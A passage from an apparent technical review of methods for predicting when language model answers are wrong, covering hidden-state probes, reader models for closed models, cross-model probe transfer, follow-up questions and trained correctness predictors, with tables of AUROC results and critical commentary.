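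| Pythia-1.4B | 0.819 | 0.952 | 0.751 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.814 | 0.965 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.824 | 0.977 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 0.990 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.819 | 0.983 | 0.751 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.837 | 0.985 | 0.768 |

The largest reader is 18 times the size of the smallest, but the seven readers' RAGTruth scores differ by at most 0.023. All seven score higher than ReDeEP (0.733), an earlier method that needs the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Singh and colleagues find it especially striking that the 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 8-billion-parameter one.

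That last result is weak, and it makes more sense to treat the two models as tied on RAGTruth. The gap is 0.005 in this table and 0.003 in another table in the same paper, while each score has a standard error of about 0.01 with about 2,260 test examples. The larger Llama also did better on MedHallu, LLM-AggreFact and two of the other training datasets.

The scores of all seven readers fall in a narrow range partly because the classifiers share some inputs. One of the 18 signals is the output of HHEM, Vectara's ready-made detector of unsupported statements. Two others are the number of words the answer shares with the source and the ratio of their lengths. These three signals are the same for every reader, which brings the scores closer together. Singh and colleagues attribute about half of the classifier's decisions to attention on the source document. But that half is spread over hundreds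 of numbers, while HHEM contributes only one, so it doesn't show how well the attention signals would do alone.

The task probably matters more. If a document gives the year of a merger as 2021 and the answer gives 2019, a small model can detect the mismatch without any prior information about the merger. Prior knowledge is more useful for checking medical answers, and on MedHallu the larger reader did better in all three model families with two sizes.

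These detectors therefore check whether an answer agrees with a supplied document, not whether it is true. If a company's price list is out of date, an answer that copies the old price should pass. If a user asks for the capital of Australia without supplying a document, the signals that contributed most to detection have nothing to measure.

Even at checking claims against documents, the readers were less accurate than MiniCheck-FT5, a model built for that task. On LLM-AggreFact, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported statements) was between 67% and 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck-FT5. Singh and colleagues blame the length of the documents, which averaged about 3,000 characters in this test but had been cut to 1,200 in training. Depending on the reader, six to nine signals reversed direction, so values that had indicated an error now indicated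 a good answer. A customer whose documents are longer than those in the training data could have the same problem.

Singh and colleagues also give a separate AUROC for each of the six models that wrote the RAGTruth answers, including 0.849 for GPT-4. But their processed data didn't record which model wrote which answer, so they made up the six groups, each with 377 examples. The 0.849 therefore doesn't measure how well a reader detects GPT-4's errors.

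### A probe at the final full stop

A much simpler detector also works well on documents. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B a news article followed by a summary, and trained a logistic regression on a single vector, the hidden state at the final full stop. To create the examples, they had a GPT model write a sentence for each summary that either kept strictly to the article or added an invented detail.

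The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that were actually bad with the share of bad sentences that the probe flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The probe scored 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. A probe trained on one source also worked well on the other, while methods based on shared words did much worse when the source changed.

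The probe's F1 score fell to 0.75 on logical contradictions. To test these, O'Neill and colleagues had language models write 2,000 short stories, some with endings that contradicted the opening, such as a bald man going for a haircut. If half the endings were contradictory, flagging every ending would score 0.67, so 0.75 is modest. A larger reader, Gemma-2-27B, did help here, reaching 0.84. Training Gemma-2-9B further on stories with consistent endings raised its score to 0.89.

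Some evidence suggests that the probe partly measures repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least like errors were consistently repetitive. They also shifted the hidden states of a smaller Gemma model along the direction its own probe had learned. Shifting them toward "faithful" made 84% of the model's summaries repetitive, and shifting them toward "invented" brought repetition below 5%. A faithful summary repeats the article, so repetition is a reasonable signal for news. It would be less useful for an answer that draws a correct conclusion the document doesn't state. The near-perfect news scores may also depend on how the errors were produced, since a GPT model told to invent a detail may do so in a recognizable way.

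### Long answers with no document

Customers of closed models often ask for facts without supplying a source. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested whether a reader can help in these cases. They asked models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation and label it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them.

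Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each of five open models, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using that model's own answers. They then ran each model and its detector on answers written by the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on the model's own answers, so most of what the detectors learned also applied to other models' text.

The detectors included LoRA weights, so training changed the readers' hidden states. On Llama 3.3 70B's own answers, a probe had an AUROC of 0.867 without LoRA and 0.905 with it. An unmodified reader would therefore probably do somewhat worse on other models' answers too.

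In this test, detectors on larger models did better whichever model had written the answer, although they also had more LoRA weights to train. Every detector did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's answer may include true facts that were missing from the smaller model's training data, and that the smaller model can't distinguish from invented ones. A detector could therefore wrongly flag a frontier model's correct citation of an obscure court case. None of the five target models was a closed frontier model, so the loss on such a model's answers could be larger than 0.04.

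Even on their own models' answers, the best detectors caught only about 70% of unsupported items at a false alarm rate of 10%. If a legal memo contains 100 names and citations and 20 are invented, such a detector would flag about 14 of the invented ones and 8 real ones. That would save a lawyer a lot of checking, but the detector would miss the other six invented items.

The training answers don't have to come from the target model. In the main test, each detector was trained only on its own model's answers. Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when Obeso and colleagues trained its detector on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The type of answer mattered more. On long answers, probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers.

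### Moving the text or moving the probe

A later experiment seems to contradict all this. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of probe on each of three 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The probes worked well on the model they were trained on but performed near chance on the other two.

Obeso and colleagues used the detector's own model to process answers written by another model, so the detector always received the kind of hidden states it had been trained on. Deng and colleagues instead trained a probe on Llama's hidden states and applied it to Qwen's.

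| | Hidden states in training | Hidden states in use |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the text | Reader's | Reader's |
| Moving the probe | Model A's | Model B's |

Moving a probe from one model to another fails because the numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning across models. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Model A might represent right answers as (1, 0) and wrong ones as (−1, 0), so a probe trained on it would look at the first number. Model B might use (0, 1) and (0, −1) instead. The probe from model A would then give every answer from model B a score of zero, for an AUROC of 0.5, although model B separates right from wrong just as clearly.

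Nothing in training makes two models use the same coordinates. Each starts from its own random weights, and one could rotate all of a model's hidden states and adjust its weights to match without changing anything it writes. If $Q$ is such a rotation and $w$ is the probe's vector of weights, then

$$(Qw) \cdot (Qh) = w \cdot h$$

so the probe would have to rotate along with the hidden states. Without that, $w$ points in what is practically a random direction in the new model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so the probe picks up almost none of the signal. Equal width doesn't help, and all three models in the pilot had hidden states of the same width. Real models differ by more than a rotation, which makes matters worse.

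Rotation does preserve the distances and angles between hidden states, and this suggests a solution. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, passed the same few hundred example texts, called anchors, through every model. They then described each new text by the angle between its hidden states and those of each anchor in the same model:

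$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

With 300 anchors, each text is represented by 300 angles, and the 17th always measures its distance from anchor 17, whichever model is used. Ordinary probes performed at chance when moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but probes trained on these angles transferred well. One test was to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a math problem whether the final answer would be right. Angle-based probes trained on other models had an AUROC of 0.780. When trained with labels from the target model itself, ordinary probes had an AUROC of 0.779 and angle-based probes had 0.818.

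Transferring a probe doesn't always work. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred math probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785, so the hidden states contained the information in a form the transferred probe couldn't use. Convergence between models also seems limited in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which reports that a signal of correctness carried over in 78 of 91 pairs of models but was on average only 3.2 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

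CHORD, which Deng and colleagues developed after their pilot, also relies on relationships instead of raw coordinates. It splits the hidden states by layer, position and block of numbers, and compares these pieces. A neural network learns which patterns of similarity and distance are associated with errors. During training, the method repeatedly holds out one model and favors changes that also improve the results on that model.

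Deng and colleagues tested CHORD on eight open models, each time leaving the target's whole family out of training. CHORD's average AUROC over seven sets of questions was 0.804, compared with 0.715 for the best method that needed no training and 0.498 to 0.518 for four ordinary kinds of probe. The ordinary probes handled new types of question much better than new models, scoring 0.637 to 0.680 when only the type of question changed.

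CHORD and the anchor method both need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so neither can be used on a closed model. They would suit a company that runs several open models and wants one detector for all of them. A closed model's customer has to pass the answer's text to an open model, the reader, and probe the reader's hidden states instead. To switch to a newer reader, the customer doesn't need to transfer the old probe. They can run the same labeled answers through the new reader and train a new probe on its hidden states, because the labels apply to the questions and answers regardless of which model reads them.

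## Does combining output signals with hidden states improve the estimate?

When a customer probes a reader model's hidden states, the only output they use from the closed model is the text of its answer. But a model's outputs can also include token probabilities and replies to further questions. Some researchers use such outputs as labels, training a probe on one model to predict another model's token probabilities. Others use them as features for a classifier, alone or with hidden states.

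### A larger model's confidence as a label

Most of the probes described so far needed answers marked right or wrong. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) instead used labels from a larger language model. They wanted to distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which here comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from open-ended text.

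One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one right continuation. A small model may be uncertain about it, but a much larger model should be nearly certain. The shorter text "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so both models should be uncertain. If only the small model is uncertain, it probably hasn't learned something that the larger one has, whereas if both are uncertain, the text probably allows several continuations.

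The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and compute the entropy of their next-token probabilities at each position. The main text was Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model couldn't have memorized them. Keep the positions where the small model's entropy is between 2 and 3 bits, which is about as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.
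2. Label a position "missing knowledge" if the larger model's entropy is close to zero, and "open-ended" if it is also between 2 and 3 bits. Drop the positions in between.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the label from a middle layer of the small model, whose weights stay fixed. After training, the probe no longer needs the larger model.

The narrow range in step 1 is necessary because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. Without it, a probe could score well just by estimating the small model's entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the labels and the token before each position, since almost any model has high entropy after a full stop.

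The table shows the AUROC for probes trained only on Wikipedia. The baseline uses the small model's own entropy.

| Small and large model | Baseline, Wikipedia | Probe, Wikipedia | Probe, code | Probe, European Parliament | Probe, Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

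The small model's hidden states contain a good deal of information about what a larger model would know, and much of it carries over to other kinds of text. Transfer was weakest for Pythia on code. Dropping the in-between positions made the task easier. When Ahdritz and colleagues kept them and split the labels at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to about 75%.

One variant needs neither labels nor a larger model. For each of the small model's most likely next tokens, it shows the model the text with that token added as a hint, then a document separator, then the original text again. If the model lacks knowledge, it should copy the hint and become much more certain. If the text is open-ended, the hint should make less difference. The score is the lowest entropy across the hints. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but only 0.61 for LLaMA 30B and about 0.54, close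 to guessing, for the Pythia models.

This method doesn't directly measure whether an answer is true, because its labels are based on the larger model's confidence, and that model may be confident in something false. The method also excludes positions where the small model is confident, so it would miss a confident error such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

A closed model could supply the labels only if it returned its full next-token distribution at every position in a user's text, which current closed models don't do. The 20 most likely tokens that OpenAI returns would be enough to recognize near-zero entropy, because a single token then has almost all the probability. But a user would need a separate request for each position, and a chat model might reply to the unfinished sentence instead of continuing it. Using the probe to diagnose a closed model's own uncertainty would require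 that model's hidden states.

An open model reading a closed model's answer could serve as the small model. The probe might then show whether a high perplexity comes from missing knowledge or only from unexpected wording. Ahdritz and colleagues didn't test this.

### Follow-up questions

*Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) builds features from the target's own replies. After the target answers, it receives about 50 yes/no questions, each in a separate request. Some are about the answer, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", but many have little to do with it, such as "Can you create images?" Each feature is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as in the True/False method described earlier.

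A logistic regression then learns a weight for each feature from 1,000 to 5,000 marked answers. Sam and colleagues also included the model's confidence before and after answering and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the options.

They compared this with a linear probe on the target's hidden state at the last token, which they could do only for open models. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B. The last column uses only the probability of a "yes" reply to "Do you think your answer is correct?"

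| Question set | Follow-up questions | Hidden-state probe | One question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short factual answers) | 0.948 | 0.652 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.949 | 0.699 | 0.793 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.840 | 0.786 | 0.676 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 0.678 | 0.605 | 0.504 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.833 | 0.891 | 0.549 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.516 |
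| DHate (classifying hate speech) | 0.858 | 0.978 | 0.661 |

Across seven question sets and three sizes of Llama 3, the follow-up questions outperformed the probe in 12 of 21 comparisons. Their advantage was largest on factual questions and reading comprehension, but the probe may have been a weak baseline there. Its AUROC on Natural Questions was between 0.65 and 0.71, while Xi and colleagues' probe, using a different model, reached 0.826 on a similar set it wasn't trained on. A probe also has to fit thousands of weights, which is hard with so few labeled answers.

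The probe's high scores on DHate may also be misleading. If a model calls nearly every post hateful, a probe can predict the model's errors by learning to recognize hate speech, without detecting any uncertainty.

The advantage on factual questions disappeared with closed models. On Natural Questions, the follow-up method had an AUROC of 0.676 for GPT-3.5 and 0.678 for GPT-4o mini. Semantic entropy did slightly better for GPT-3.5 (0.706), as did self-consistency for GPT-4o mini (0.696). The smaller training set used for these models doesn't explain the drop, because Llama 3 70B had the same number of marked answers and scored 0.953. The method did better on mathematics and programming. For GPT-4o mini, it reached 0.732 on GSM8K and 0.792 on programming contests, while semantic entropy scored about 0.55 on both.

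Sam and colleagues also tested the predictor on a different question set from the one it was trained on. With Llama 3 70B, a predictor trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.896 on Natural Questions, and one trained on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.793 on SQuAD. The hidden-state probes fell to chance. The single question about correctness, which needs no training, scored 0.798 on Natural Questions and 0.782 on SQuAD, so the other 50 or so questions added almost nothing on SQuAD.

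If a provider hides token probabilities, one can ask each follow-up question several times and use the share of "yes" replies. Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval by sampling from the probabilities that OpenAI returned, and AUROC fell by less than 0.02. This isn't strong evidence, since the full method scored only 0.589 there and had little to lose. It is also expensive. Ten samples for each of 50 questions would mean 500 short replies for every answer. Their theory suggests that the weights have an error of order

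$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of marked answers and $k$ the number of samples per question. A larger training set therefore calls for more samples per question too.

Sam and colleagues also replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as one about wind in an ancient forest, and the probability of "yes" still helped predict errors. The follow-up questions generally worked better, but the result suggests that the method doesn't rely solely on the model's ability to assess its own answer. The replies seem to work partly as indirect measurements of the model's state, whatever the questions mean.

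### Rephrased questions

Another way to get more information from a closed model is to change the wording of the question. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had a model rewrite each multiple-choice question ten times, collected an answer to each version, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the confidence. The answers vary because the wording does, so this works even if the user can't control the temperature.

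Although the paper is about closed models, the tests used Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models. The best rephrasing method had a higher AUROC than the models' token probabilities in all nine comparisons, for example 0.847 versus 0.741 for Mistral 7B on difficult school science questions. But rephrasing also made the answers less accurate. Mistral's accuracy on those questions fell from 74% to 60%, probably because some rewritten questions no longer meant the same thing. Some of the AUROC gain may therefore come from new errors that were easy to detect. Token probabilities had the better Brier score, which also penalizes the lost accuracy, in seven of the nine comparisons. A user could avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original answer and using the rephrasings only to score it.

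### When should two signals beat one?

Two signals help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.75, and its scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width. If $d$ is the distance between the centers of those curves, measured in standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two signals' noise, then adding the signals gives

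$$d_{\text{combined}} = d \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \rho}}$$

With independent noise, the combined AUROC is 0.83. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.76, hardly worth the trouble.

Combining signals also requires enough answers marked correct or incorrect to learn how to weight each signal. A few hundred may be plenty for two numbers, such as a probe's output and a stated confidence. They are far too few to learn separate weights for thousands of hidden-state values, and with that many values, a useful output signal can have too little influence on the estimate.

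In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) tested whether different signals lead to different mistakes. They predicted the errors of Qwen3.5-9B from its hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns, and the sizes and effects of each layer's contributions. Hidden states were clearly the best single source. The other signals were right on a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state classifier got wrong. That is no better than a coin flip, so the weaker signals must share many of that classifier's mistakes, although the paper takes the result as a sign that the signals complement each other.

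Combining the signals improved the estimate only slightly. When the model answered from memory, the AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.814 on Natural Questions and from 0.859 to 0.874 on TriviaQA, neither of which was in the training data. All four kinds of signal come from a single pass through the same model, so their overlap isn't surprising. A version of semantic entropy that used ten extra answers scored 0.921 on TriviaQA. Sampling might therefore have been a better signal to add, but Liu, Tang and Tung didn't include it.

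### Adding a few output features to a large probe

Output features might help more when a probe is used on a new kind of question. Hidden states contain a lot of information about the topic and format, which a probe can wrongly treat as signs of an error. The meaning of a low token probability varies less across topics.

Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, tested this with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on six question sets. They trained random forests to predict errors from the 4,096 numbers in a middle-layer hidden state, with and without added output features. For multiple-choice questions, they used five output features, the probabilities of the four options and the entropy of those probabilities. For short answers, they used four, the average and most extreme values of token probability and entropy. They tested each classifier on a question set it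 hadn't seen in training.

In Ha and Vo's tests, combining output signals with hidden states improved accuracy at predicting errors in 33 of 36 cases, including all 18 with short answers. The three exceptions all used SWAG, a set of commonsense questions about what happens next. The AUROC rose by an average of 0.049 on short answers and 0.015 on multiple-choice questions. For Llama 2, a classifier trained on SQuAD and tested on TriviaQA improved from 0.669 to 0.782, nearly as good as one trained on TriviaQA itself (0.796). Ha and Vo call their results inconclusive because the added features sometimes made performance worse, but the results are more encouraging than that description.

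They attribute the failures to the classifier giving the output features too little weight. When they measured how much each feature affected the predictions, the output features usually ranked highest, but for Llama 2 on SWAG none of them did. If hidden-state features were taking weight away from the output features, keeping only the 300 most informative hidden-state values should have increased the benefit of adding output features, and using five layers should have reduced it. The results followed that order in 24 of 36 tests, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

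The experiment also did not test the output features alone, so it does not rule out that the hidden states added little to the estimate on new question sets.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *GENUINE*, compared combined features with each kind alone, though not on new question sets. They warn that joining the two kinds directly favors hidden states, which supply many more features. Their method processes each kind separately, using the grammatical structure of the answer, and learns how to balance them. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.809 without the balancing step and 0.903 for output features alone. Balancing therefore recovered most of the loss from adding hidden states, but didn't produce a better estimate than leaving them out. Hidden states were more useful on long answers, and using them alone worked best on financial questions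 and news summaries.

Bad labels can easily cancel gains of this size. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed 1% of the training labels, AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.894 to 0.821. With 2% changed, it fell to 0.705. Sánchez's document test showed that automatic grading can have error rates this high.

Someone with few marked answers can avoid learning thousands of weights at once by training the probe on one part of the data, then using another part to learn how to combine its output with a single output signal. The parts must be separate because a probe looks too accurate on its own training examples. With no marked answers, one can put two signals on the same scale and add them. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) does this with stated confidence and a measure of how much the model hedges in its written reasoning, relative to how much it checks its work. Adding the signals this way gives them equal weight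 even if one is more informative, and the hedging measure needs reasoning text that many closed models don't show.

None of these experiments combined a closed target's outputs with a reader's hidden states. That combination is more likely to meet the first condition, because signals from two different models are less likely to be wrong in the same way. The closest evidence is the earlier mixture of GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama 2's token probabilities, which performed better than either signal alone.

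### Training the reasoning and the estimator together

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, took a different approach, which changes the target's written reasoning so that hidden states reveal more about whether the answer is right. They used two models of the same size. One reasons in writing and answers, without stating a confidence. The other, the estimator, reads the question, reasoning and answer, and computes a confidence $c$ from its last hidden state. Training alternates between them:

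1. Keep the estimator fixed and train the answering model by reinforcement learning. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward is

$$z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

2. Keep the answering model fixed, collect new answers from it, and train the estimator to predict which are right.

A wrong answer gets a reward of −0.81 if its estimated confidence is 0.9, and −0.01 if it is 0.1. The answering model therefore gets a higher reward when its reasoning leads the estimator to assign low confidence to its wrong answers.

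The table shows the AUROC for models built on Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The stated confidence comes from a model trained by reinforcement learning to report it accurately.

| Training and test questions | Trained stated confidence | Estimator without alternation | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 0.596 | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 0.646 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
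| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 0.625 | 0.862 | 0.878 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 0.600 | 0.684 | 0.698 |

Most of the improvement over stated confidence comes from using an estimator at all. Alternating training adds another 0.014 to 0.043. With Llama 3.1 8B, it helped on familiar questions, but after training on HotpotQA it slightly lowered the AUROC on other question sets, from 0.746 to 0.737. In one test, extended training worsened the estimator's Brier score on unfamiliar questions from 0.184 to 0.258, even as its score on the training data kept improving. Xu and colleagues suggest that such overfitting explains why some earlier studies found stated confidence to be better.

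The paper also compares its system with the stated confidence of four commercial models. On HotpotQA, the system had an AUROC of 0.800, compared with 0.671 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.603 for GPT-5 mini, 0.537 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.509 for Gemini 3 Flash. On mathematics, the system scored 0.878, and the commercial models scored between 0.557 and 0.686.

The comparison is lopsided because Xu and colleagues trained their system on graded answers to the same kinds of questions, while the commercial models had no such help. All four commercial models are also smaller and cheaper than their companies' best. Each system judged its own answers, so the results don't measure how well the estimator would detect a commercial model's errors.

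A customer can't use the full method on a closed model, because they can't retrain the model. But the estimator needs only text, so a customer could train one on a closed model's marked answers. It would probably lose some accuracy if the provider hid the model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues didn't try this on the four commercial models.

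## Can a model be trained to spot the errors of many others?

Most recent correctness predictors are language models fine-tuned on answers marked right or wrong. They need only text, so one predictor can learn from the answers of several models, including closed ones.

### Early predictors for one target

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, introduced a predictor called APRICOT. They trained it in four steps:

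1. Put 12,000 questions to the target model and mark its answers right or wrong.
2. Group similar questions. One group, for example, had three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint or part of one.
3. Label every answer in a group with the target's accuracy on that group. If the target got two of the three pint questions right, all three answers get a label of 0.67.
4. Fine-tune DeBERTaV3, a small language model, to predict the label from the question and the target's answer.

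The group average is meant to be closer to a probability than a single mark of 0 or 1. Most groups had only three questions, so an answer's own mark still made up a third of its label. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, group labels gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for right-or-wrong labels. On CoQA, both kinds of label gave 0.81.

APRICOT separated GPT-3.5's correct answers from its wrong ones better than did GPT-3.5's stated confidence, whose AUROC was at most 0.63 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on CoQA. But on TriviaQA, APRICOT did almost as well from the question alone, with an AUROC of 0.71, so it had mostly learned which kinds of question GPT-3.5 gets wrong. Such a predictor would warn a user about "Sydney" only if GPT-3.5 often missed questions about capitals. Seeing the answer helped more on CoQA, where it raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82.

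Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, used a simple logistic regression instead of a fine-tuned model. They varied the prompt by, for example, translating it into French and back, reordering or repeating sentences, and removing common words. The regression used 11 numbers, most of which measured how much the target's answers varied in wording and meaning. With 1,000 marked answers from GPT-4, it had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96 on four question sets, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 for the best method that needed no training.

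A regression trained on Mistral 7B's answers worked almost as well for GPT-4 as one trained on GPT-4's own answers, with an AUROC at most 0.02 lower. Transfer was sometimes worse. On CoQA, a regression trained on a Llama 2 model's answers scored 0.79 for the open model Flan-UL2, while one trained on Flan-UL2's own answers scored 0.87. Pedapati and colleagues tested transfer only within the same question set. Their method needs about five replies for each change to the prompt, or up to 25 requests for every answer a user checks.

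### One predictor for eight models

If a predictor trained on one model's mistakes works for another, it makes sense to train on the mistakes of several. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *Generalized Correctness Models*, partly because they had found that models predict their own errors no better than other models do. They collected free-text answers to MMLU questions from eight open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and a judge model graded each answer against the reference answer.

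Each training example starts with the task, which is to grade a named model's responses. It then gives the question, the full response and an instruction to reply "yes" or "no", followed by the correct reply. Training uses LoRA, and the loss is computed only on that reply. The confidence in a new answer is the trained model's probability of "yes".

Xiao and colleagues compared this general predictor with eight single-target predictors, each trained the same way on about 10,000 answers from one model. The table gives results for two of the targets. Accuracy is the share of answers the predictor correctly classified as right or wrong.

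| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict without training | 0.741 | 0.219 | 0.807 | 0.789 | 0.197 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-32B, shown five similar marked answers | 0.811 | 0.103 | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.119 | 0.796 |
| Trained on this target only | 0.792 | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.796 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Trained on all eight models | 0.820 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

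Gemma got 78.8% of the questions right, so a predictor that called every answer right would have an accuracy of 0.788. The single-target predictor barely beat that accuracy, although its AUROC shows that it ranked the answers fairly well. The general predictor had a higher AUROC than the single-target one for all eight targets, averaging 0.866 compared with 0.825.

Some of this advantage comes from longer training. The general predictor learned from about 80,000 answers, while each single-target predictor made one pass through its own 10,000. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.894 for the single-target predictor and 0.912 for the general one. The gap was about half as large as before, and more passes through one target's answers helped as much as a single pass through all the targets' answers. Someone who uses only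 one model might do nearly as well by marking that model's answers and training for longer.

The eight models also answered the same questions, so the general predictor was often trained on both right and wrong answers to the same question. It couldn't tell those answers apart using the question alone, which may have made it rely more on the answers themselves.

### What the predictor learns from

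To find out what the predictor uses, Xiao and colleagues trained versions with less information. The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.1 8B's answers.

| What the predictor receives | Trained on this target only | Trained on all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and the letter chosen | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone raises the general predictor's score from 0.5, the level of guessing, to 0.781, which is nearly three-quarters of its total gain. Adding the letter raises the score by another 0.071, presumably because Qwen3-8B can answer many of the questions correctly itself. The rest of the response adds 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this last gain to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than "4". But the responses averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning, so the predictor may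 also have detected mistakes in that reasoning.

Removing the target's name had little effect on ranking. The AUROC of the version given only the letter fell from 0.852 to 0.847, but its accuracy fell more, from 0.789 to 0.763.

### New models and new questions

Since the name adds so little, the predictor should also work for models it has never seen. Xiao and colleagues tested it on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B, which were not in the training data. The AUROC for Phi-3-mini was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. For Qwen3-32B, the two predictors scored 0.877 and 0.876. Qwen3-32B's own yes/no verdict reached 0.861 without any training, so a trained predictor could improve little on it for this stronger model.

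New questions caused more trouble. The table compares predictors on TriviaQA:

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one target's TriviaQA answers | 0.844 | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Trained on eight models' MMLU answers | 0.828 | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| The same, after adjustment with 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.844 | 0.031 | 0.896 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the predictor generalizes less well across datasets than across model families. This applies only to its probabilities, since it ranked answers as well as the predictor trained on TriviaQA did. Adjusting the probabilities to match observed accuracy on five percent of the data, about 700 marked answers, brought the ECE close to that of the TriviaQA predictor. Training on both question sets from the start improved the ranking slightly, but for Llama 3.1 8B it raised the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.029 to 0.046.

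The questions in both sets have short, definite answers, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. The targets were also all open models, and an 8-billion-parameter model can answer many of the questions itself. The same approach may not work on frontier models' errors, which are mostly on much harder questions.

### Predicting frontier models' errors

In September 2026, Hayes and colleagues released Pinocchio, which was built to spot other models' errors. Its training data has 32,419 answers from seven models: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. The questions come from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which use images. The main version is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives the names of the benchmark and target model, the question and the first 800 characters of the answer. It chooses between "(i) No" and "(ii) Yes", and the probability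 of "(ii) Yes" is used as the confidence.

Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863 on 1,953 answers to questions it had not seen. The targets' stated confidence scored 0.610, and a combination of stated confidence and answer length scored 0.649. GPT-5-mini scored only 0.532 when asked, without training, how likely each answer was to be right. These test answers all came from the three weaker models in the training data. Pinocchio also scored 0.852 to 0.862 on the four stronger models, but Hayes and colleagues didn't measure those models' stated confidence, so Pinocchio's advantage over it is unknown. Sánchez's document test suggests that Fable 5's stated confidence may be harder to beat.

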